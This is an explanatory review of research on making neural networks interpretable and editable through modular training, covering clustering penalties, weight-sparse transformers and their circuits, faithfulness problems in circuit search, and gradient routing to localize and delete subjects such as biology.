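In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) compared circuits in MNIST networks trained in five ways. One task was to find the neurons that distinguish an 8 from a 3, which Nainani treats as a circuit for detecting circles. The other was to look for a circuit that detects straight lines, using 4 and 9. An automated search copied activations from one digit's run into the other's and kept the neurons that best restored the original output. The table gives the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's (lower is better), and the share of connections that the circuit leaves out.

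| Training | Circles: difference | Circles: left out | Lines: difference | Lines: left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 86.4% | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 95.5% | 1.38 | 95.6% |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 98.6% | 1.33 | 98.4% |

The circuits shrank, but most of the improvement in matching the full network also appeared with the ordinary L1 penalty, and the two penalties were practically tied on straight lines. The distance penalty mainly made the circuits sparser, and the networks trained with it were already sparser. Nainani also warns that squeezing a network this hard might leave all its neurons polysemantic, in which case a smaller circuit wouldn't be easier to understand.

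### Modules that steer an agent

Reinforcement learning tests function more directly, because an agent's actions show what a module controls. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents to move through small grids. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one in two dimensions and one in three, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The networks that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

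The researchers combined neuron swaps with a logarithmic version of the distance penalty, which is lower for one large weight than for two weights half its size. They removed the weakest connections and trained the network further without the penalty. To find modules automatically, they started with a standard algorithm for detecting communities in graphs, then merged neighbouring modules as long as this raised a combined score. This score is higher when modules have few outside links and match groups of neurons with correlated activity.

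The modules corresponded to directions of movement, such as left and right or up and down. At the point where the modules appeared, the agents' success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 89 to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues then disabled single modules by replacing all their parameters with −50. In one network this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a less strongly penalized network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. Large negative weights leading to an action suppress it almost automatically, so these figures mostly show which outputs a module feeds. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions that ended in failure didn't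 rise, which is better evidence of separate functions because it shows that the remaining modules could still steer sensibly.

The penalty can separate horizontal from vertical movement because the two need different inputs and control different actions, but it can't keep a concept in one module if every part of the task depends on it. In the key task, both modules used the information about which key was the target, however strong the penalty, because the agent needs it to move correctly in either direction.

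Sparse wiring was also useful in a network that played the video game Pong. The network formed only one module, but its few remaining links showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. Soligo and colleagues retrained it without that input to make it robust to different opponents, and it performed only slightly worse.

In 2024, Margalit and colleagues used a topographic penalty. They arranged a layer's neurons on a simulated sheet of brain tissue and encouraged neighbours to have correlated activity. The penalty acts on activations rather than the lengths of links between neurons. It could put neurons with similar responses side by side, which would make a concept easier to find on the sheet, but it wouldn't by itself stop a distant region from handling the same concept.

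### Choosing the clusters in advance

The simplest penalty assigns every neuron to a cluster before training and punishes links between clusters directly. Golechha, Cope and Schoots introduced it as an "enmeshment loss" in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024). Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define clusterability as the share of a layer's squared weights that stay within clusters:

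$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,C$$

With k equal clusters, random weights give C = 1/k. Even a clustering algorithm could raise C to only about 0.6 for an ordinary image classifier with two clusters. Golechha and colleagues found that choosing clusters carefully brought no lasting benefit, so they divided the neurons into equal groups in numerical order.

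The loss doesn't prevent weights from being rescaled to raise C. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, each with a single incoming weight of 1. One neuron's weight comes from its own cluster and the other's comes from a different cluster, so C is 0.5. Dividing the second neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises C to 1/1.01, or 0.99, but doesn't change the output. The larger outgoing weights don't reduce the score if they stay within a cluster or if the next layer has no penalty.

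Golechha and colleagues used ablation to test what each cluster does. They trained a network with four clusters on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and it was more than 95% accurate on every class. They then ran it with a single cluster turned on, and again with a single cluster turned off. Cluster 3 was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and cluster 1 for trucks. Cluster 0 handled ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The clusters began as arbitrary groups, so this is real specialization, though some sharing is unavoidable with ten classes and four clusters.

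After automated pruning, the circuit for a class was also larger in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, with 61% more parameters on average. On MNIST the average difference was about 38%, but it ranged from 8% to 68% across digits.

The researchers also argue that clusters reduce the number of features a layer can represent. They rely on a lemma that guarantees room for roughly e^(ε²n/8) nearly perpendicular directions in n dimensions, where ε is the permitted distortion. For ε = 0.5, the lemma guarantees about 8.9 million directions in 512 dimensions, but only about 59 in total for eight separate blocks of 64. But these figures are minimums. Eight blocks of 64 can hold 512 perfectly perpendicular directions, and more if some overlap, so the argument doesn't show that clustering removes superposition.

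### From toy tasks to language models

Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work on larger problems, and Soligo and colleagues' agents are equally small. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, the language model GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), on Wikipedia text. They penalized links between four clusters in the feed-forward layers and compared the result with a model fine-tuned without the penalty. The matrices leading into these layers could generally be clustered more than those leading out before performance suffered.

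On 1,000 samples, most of the clustered model's correct predictions needed only one or two clusters, whereas a large fraction of the ordinary model's needed three or four. The four clusters contributed to similar numbers of samples. The penalty evidently made the clusters less dependent on each other, but this test doesn't show that any of them handles a particular subject, grammatical role or other nameable job. Attention and the residual stream remained intact, so a prediction that needed only one cluster may have needed little from the feed-forward layers.

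An engineer with a language model to release still lacks the experiment that worked on photographs of deer and trucks. It would switch off each of the model's clusters in turn and measure the damage on medicine, law and other subjects separately. The photographs come with labels that the network is trained to predict, but next-word prediction does not require a network to keep medicine apart from law. A penalty on links between clusters encourages some separation without specifying which subjects to separate.

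## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

A penalty on links between clusters doesn't restrict the weights inside each cluster, so a cluster can be as tangled as an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead limited connections throughout the network. They trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand could be nonzero. For simple tasks, they found circuits small enough to explain in full and used ablation to show that the model depends on them. Later work has weakened some of this evidence, because the method for finding circuits can also produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

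### A fixed budget of connections

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers call channels. The training text is Python code, and each training step has two parts:

1. A standard optimizer adjusts all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In every weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

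The share of nonzero weights is the same in every matrix. It starts at 100% and usually shrinks to its target over the first half of training. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. A table that predicts the next token from the current one alone stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the model.

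Setting almost all weights to zero discourages a network from spreading a concept over many channels, because each extra channel uses more of the few nonzero weights. Suppose one neuron detects a concept and five others use it. If the concept occupies one channel, this takes six weights, one to write it and five to read it. If it is spread over ten channels and all five neurons read every channel, it takes 60. Putting two concepts in one channel can also take more weights, because a neuron that uses only one of them needs extra connections to cancel the other.

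The limit also rules out two workarounds that other constraints allow. Rescaling weights doesn't reduce the number of connections, because even a tiny weight counts as one, and mixing channels freely would increase it by turning many zeros into non-zero weights.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

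The search gives each node i a switch m_i, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if not. A discarded node stays frozen at its average activation over the training text:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad \text{minimize}\quad L_{\text{task}}+c\sum_i m_i$$

The number c sets the penalty for keeping a node. An on-off switch has no useful derivative, so the search adjusts a continuous number behind each switch and uses an approximate derivative. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to the model giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

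### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the right closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

| Step | Nodes | Edges | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 reads the token | 2 channel reads | 4 | One channel marks an opening double quote, the other an opening single quote; both feed both neurons |
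| Layer 0 neurons | 2 neurons, 2 channel writes | 2 | Neuron 985 is positive for either quote; neuron 460 is positive for double and negative for single |
| Layer 10 attention, head 82 | 2 channel reads, 1 key, 1 value, 1 query | 2 | The key carries "there is a quote here", the value carries its type |
| Head 82 writes its result | 1 channel write | 1 | A positive number favours a closing double quote, a negative one a single quote |

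An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies the values of the tokens that match best. Here the query is almost constant, so the head attends to whichever token has the quote key and copies its type. To check this simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant over all the training text. This raised the loss by about 18% as much as setting the query to zero did, so a constant accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect.

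The channel that head 82 writes to also has a clear meaning outside the task. Across ordinary code, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example because it was clean, and they note that other nodes in the circuit are less clean.

### Smaller circuits and the two-sided test

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar loss on the training text.

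Counting edges favours the sparse model. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most do nothing useful, while a sparse model might have ten. But the sparse model's advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

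The ablation results are more important for localization. The circuit still performs the task when everything outside it is frozen at its average, but performance collapses when only the circuit's nodes are frozen.

This is stronger evidence than a label or a successful probe, neither of which would show whether the mechanism also exists elsewhere in the model. If a second copy could take over, removing the circuit would do little harm. The collapse is therefore evidence of exclusivity but not of purity, because the test measures only damage to the task itself. The two neurons and the key and value channels in the string circuit have 41 edges, and 32 of them connect to parts of the model outside the circuit.

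The researchers tested another circuit differently, by using it to predict the complete model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake. It also closed too many brackets when the researchers put unmatched ones in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

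### Circuits that pruning can create

Drori's replication, which used two-layer models trained on simple stories, raises doubts about the claim that a circuit is sufficient. One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have created that behavior by choosing which nodes to freeze.

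Circuits for real tasks could misrepresent the model too. One attention head attended specifically to the name in the full model, but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can then predict the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The model itself predicted the right pronoun for 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found only a circuit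 that used the second name and failed on same-gender sentences.

Normalization explains part of the problem, much as it did in SoLU models. Discarding nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the last LayerNorm multiplies what remains by a larger factor, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another.

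Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori's method also differed from Gao and colleagues' in setting discarded nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' necessity test offers some protection against unfaithful circuits, since removing a circuit that the model never used should do little harm. However, a circuit can contain some nodes that the model needs and still misrepresent how the model uses them. A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary switches off whichever combination of discarded nodes does the most damage and leaves the rest running. A faithful circuit should still work under those conditions.

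### Where the complexity could have gone

As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few large values. On this one measure, the networks didn't compensate for having fewer connections by using their activations in more complicated ways.

With fewer connections, circuits shrink, but the size of each activation may carry more information. The researchers replaced every node's activation in a circuit with one of two values, "on" or "off", and measured how well the circuit performed. Circuits for many tasks still worked, but in models of the same total size, circuits generally worked better after this change when more of the weights were non-zero. The results are noisy, but they suggest that circuits in models with fewer connections depend more on exact magnitudes. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, has three meaningful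 levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

Some complexity also remains in the parts the explanations omit. The six channels in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 edges. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges, because these seemed mostly to amplify signals already in the circuit. To test this, they replaced each of two omitted contributions with a simple linear function. Loss rose about a fifth as much as when they removed the contribution, so amplification explains most of its effect but not all. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling nodes to simplify a circuit can hide superposition if others do it less carefully.

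Freezing discarded nodes at their averages hides complexity too, because it removes whatever variation they normally contribute. In early experiments, the researchers replaced discarded activations with real values from other text and found it much harder to get working circuits. Drori found that circuits left out many of the 20 nodes whose removal hurt the task most. These nodes often had dense activations that seemed impossible to interpret. Drori suspects they only keep the activations in a normal range, but nobody has shown this.

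### Explaining one weight at a time

Because a circuit describes a model only on one task, its parts could have other functions elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) therefore tests single weights on general text. The procedure switches off one weight and records where the model's predictions change. A language model looks at these places and writes short rules in code for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The best of typically 100 candidate rules then faces a test on new text:

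$$r = 1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_off is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. A perfect rule gives r = 1. A second score uses the same formula, but with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. This score should be close to 0. To pass, a rule needs at least 0.75 on the first score and at most 0.25 on the second, and it can't apply to more than half of all tokens. A random rule that applied to half the tokens would score about 0.5 on both.

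In two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, 17 to 35% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 5 to 9% in two dense models. Another version of the analysis gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models. In that version, almost none of the dense models' weights passed once the researchers required the scores to hold up across different text samples. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but they were always higher for the sparse models.

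Most non-zero weights still have no explanation. Some may need more expressive rules. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. It scored 0.83 when rules could also use the previous eight tokens.

The weights also show differences that a neuron's label leaves out. In Drori's model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has some weights that raise its activity for "said" and "whispered", and others that lower it for "thought" and "believed". A rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Many weights could pass with the same rule, so the study measures something close to purity but not exclusivity.

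### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Chips process dense blocks of numbers efficiently but not weights scattered through a matrix. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its dense matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but don't think sparse models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones.

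Increasing the models' total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made them both more capable and easier to interpret, because each neuron had fewer connections. Reducing the number of non-zero weights at a fixed total size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge a year later.

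The fully explained behaviours are also very simple. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. OpenAI's summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that much of the models' computation remains uninterpreted. An engineer who wants to remove medical knowledge would need circuits for thousands of facts, rather than for a single choice between two quotation marks.

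### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

Training rewards accurate translation of activations between the two models. It also rewards hybrids whose predictions match the dense model's. In a hybrid, one model processes the text up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the calculation. Each hybrid switches models only once, because there are too many possible combinations of layers to train on all of them.

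The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In the first test, they gave both models a double-quoted string and moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its single-quote value. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "while", and the dense model became somewhat more likely to end the line with a colon.

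This shows that the translated directions influence the dense model's behaviour in the expected way. It doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, or that it stores the concept only in that direction. Training the bridges encourages this kind of agreement, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. To test whether the concept is stored only in that direction, they could remove the direction from the dense model and check whether the model still matches quotation marks.

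### Making existing models sparse

Methods that start from a trained model take less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each number passed between A and B is a unit with few inputs and outputs, and researchers can switch off each unit separately. Yan, Huang and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small this way, then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start, and needed less than 1% as much text.

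On two of four tasks, removing circuits from the model trained to be sparse had almost no effect on performance or even improved it. This conflicts with the two-sided result of Gao and colleagues, but the comparison isn't direct. In the model Yan and colleagues tested, about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' model, and activations weren't restricted. Yan and colleagues also chose circuits by estimating each unit's effect instead of learning switches. Still, the result suggests that moderate sparsity doesn't guarantee circuits that pass the necessity test.

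*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that makes only attention sparse. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, the method kept about 0.4% of the attention connections without raising the loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges.

Fewer weights don't always make a computation simpler, however. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and compared the circuits for 100 classes before and after. The pruned circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively. But among circuits that matched their models equally well, those from the pruned model had slightly more nodes than the original's, which contained 15% of all nodes on average. They also overlapped with each other at least as much as before. Zhang prevented LayerNorm from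 amplifying the remaining nodes, an effect that otherwise made the most heavily pruned models' circuits look smaller. Removing weights after training gives a model little opportunity to reorganize, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their models under the constraint and gave them many more channels.

A designer can also leave the weights dense and restrict the activations much more severely. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, only 8 of which can be active at each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict when those neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. On 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the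 model's prediction, with a median of 12. The rest of the model, including attention, kept running during this test.

Removing the 11 neurons in the circuit that the researchers examined most closely cut the probability of the right word to 20% of its original value, so the circuit was not fully necessary for the prediction. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons.

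## Assigning concepts to a region by masking gradients

Sparse weights make circuits smaller, but training still determines where in the network each circuit forms. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for the designer to choose the region, by letting selected training examples change only the weights in it. Deleting that region afterwards tests whether the concept is there.

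Most other constraints, such as expert routers and penalties on links between clusters, don't let the designer choose where each concept goes. Labelled concept layers do, but their scores can also carry information beyond the labelled concepts.

### Which weights an example may change

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change with each weight. These derivatives are the gradient, and the optimizer uses them to adjust the weights. Cloud and colleagues leave the forward pass intact and block part of the backward pass. For activations a and a mask m of ones and zeros, the network passes on

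$$a' = m\odot a+(1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists position by position. The function stop(a) has the same value as a but sends no gradient back. So a′ always equals a, but only the positions where m is 1 pass gradients back to the weights that produced them.

Consider a toy network with two regions of one weight each, u for general knowledge and v for medicine. Its prediction is (u + v)x. Suppose u = 0.2, v = 0.1, the input x is 1 and the right answer is 1. The prediction is 0.3, which is 0.7 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error, ordinary training would raise both weights by 0.07. Gradient routing treats the two kinds of example differently:

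| Example | General weight u | Medical weight v |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as medical | stays at 0.20 | rises to 0.17 |
| Unlabelled | rises to 0.27 | rises to 0.17 |

Both weights contribute to the prediction either way. The mask controls what each region learns from, but what the general region learned elsewhere can still help predict medical text.

### Splitting a code by digit

Cloud and colleagues tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the top half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom half. One penalty discouraged large values in the code, and another discouraged correlations between its halves.

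The researchers then trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half alone. The table gives its average error per pixel. A successful split would produce a high error on digits 0 to 4 and a low error on 5 to 9.

| How the code was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties, separate main decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
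| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only digits 5–9, penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the new decoder produced nearly the same picture for every image of a digit from 0 to 4, so the bottom half held little information about them. Without the penalties, the split failed. (With a single main decoder instead of two, the new decoder did badly on both groups.) The split failed because an encoder can produce usable codes for digits it wasn't trained on. The encoder in the last row was trained without any 0s or 4s, but its codes were still good enough to redraw them, presumably because handwritten digits share many strokes. Blocking gradients assigned the digits to the two halves, but the penalties were needed to keep information about the other digits out of each half.

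A similar split worked in a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 categories, but it substantially reduced accuracy. Cloud and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the routing rather than the penalty.

### Removing a kind of text

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a 28-million-parameter language model's ability to predict children's stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the training text. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, where training makes the neurons worse at predicting such tokens. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

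When every forest story had a label, filtering (training a new model without those stories) gave the most lasting removal, but when some labels were missing, routing removed more. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text. In a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting the neurons had almost no effect.

The researchers also trained a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those neurons, trained the model on general web text for 32 steps, and retrained it on two biology texts to see how much of what they had removed would return. The table shows how much the loss exceeded its original value.

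| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to bioweapons | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Before any repair, deleting the region damaged general text more than biology, so the region held much besides biology. Biology was worse off only after repair, when perplexity remained about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above it on general text. This suggests that the region held some biology that the rest of the model couldn't quickly replace. But most of the damage to biology was easy to reverse.

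### Absorption

The middle row also shows that the effect extended beyond the 20 routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that routing creates useful features in the region, and these features also help to predict related text that has no label. Since the prediction is already better, learning the same features elsewhere in the network would improve it less.

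The toy network shows how this could work. If labelled examples have already raised v to 0.8, the prediction is exactly right, so an unlabelled medical example changes neither weight. If labelled and unlabelled examples alternate from the start, v learns from all of them and u only from the unlabelled half. By the time the error reaches zero, u has risen by about 0.23 and v by 0.47. A filter that removed only the labelled half would leave u to learn the whole 0.7 from the other half. Absorption can give routing an advantage over filtering when labels are missing, provided the region is active on unlabelled text.

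Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. At every position where the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vectors most closely aligned with this coordinate were those for "California", followed by those for words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the masking had applied only to "California". Raising the coordinate's value made the model write about California. The coordinate therefore controls the concept, but it also covers related places, and the experiment doesn't rule out that other coordinates contain information about California.

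On the forest stories, a design with separate experts for labelled and other text did badly whenever labels were missing. Only one expert per layer was active at a time, so the forest expert couldn't help with unlabelled stories. This fits the explanation, though the designs also differ in other ways.

### Measuring what leaks into the rest

Masking activations still lets labelled examples change the weights that take those activations as input. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with selective gradient masking. For labelled examples, this method calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the region. It also switches the region off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

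| Text | Region during prediction | Region's weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | on | change | fixed |
| Unlabelled | on | change | change |
| Labelled as other text | off | fixed | change |

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer, and withheld the labels from part of the Spanish text. To measure leakage, they compared each model, after deleting the region, with ordinary models trained on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish:

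$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

For example, after deletion, one model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of 0.0067. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish just as an ordinary model does.

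In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher leakage at every rate of missing labels. The region reserved for Spanish was the same size in every model, so it made up a smaller share of the weights in larger models.

Leakage is a fraction, however, and the larger models also trained on more text, so a smaller fraction doesn't mean that fewer tokens' worth of Spanish leaked. The fractions may also be too low, because deleting a region can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss exaggerates what the model has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because so much of its vocabulary is different.

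Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring unmasked gradients in a trained model. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced stronger gradients in the reserved region than in the rest of the network, and English text did the reverse. This supports absorption, but the weights outside that region received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

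### Removing biology from an encyclopedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier assigned each article a topic, and the target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

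The table converts each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 40% means a model trained on everything would have needed 40% less compute to reach the same loss. A negative value means it would have needed more.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

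Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it damaged knowledge of neighbouring sciences far more than the weak filter did. The filtered models improved on general topics because they used the compute freed by filtering to train on more general text. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that masking gave a higher biology loss at any given loss on other topics. They concede that the table makes filtering look practical, but argue that frontier models might learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses. Removing military knowledge instead of biology produced a similar pattern.

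The penalty reached 99% partly because the region had never learned most of the biology that an ordinary model learns. The model's compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion. In a looser version, the researchers enlarged the region and also let biology text update the embeddings and some output weights. The penalty was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. This is better evidence of localization, because the model had learned much more biology before deletion, but the removal was less complete.

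### How quickly the knowledge returns

To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the biology tokens each model needed to match a model trained on everything. The comparison includes RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of the target text.

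| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking was about as durable as never training on biology articles, and seven times as durable as RMU. Part of the resistance could have come from the masked model's poorer general performance, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when they reached its loss on general topics. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, which suggests that deletion had disconnected some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

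### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject beside every feed-forward layer. Text about a subject activates the general network and that subject's module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights. The other modules stay off during the forward pass, unlike in the original method.

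Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing modules gave results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. Retraining on about half a million tokens of a removed subject restored little more knowledge than it did in the filtered models, but it largely reversed the effect of an unlearning method. They expect that more retraining would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

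Low-rank adapters did about as well as routing when every text had a label. The researchers trained each adapter on one subject, on top of a frozen model that had never seen that subject, so the other weights couldn't learn it. Routing did better when half the labels were missing. On removed subjects, the compute ratio (the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss) was 0.60 for the modules and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The modules also combined better than the adapters, which interfered with each other, and virology performance held steady with all four modules on.

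As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, modules and filtering both left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. General training provides much of what a model needs to predict specialist text, and deleting a module doesn't remove that.

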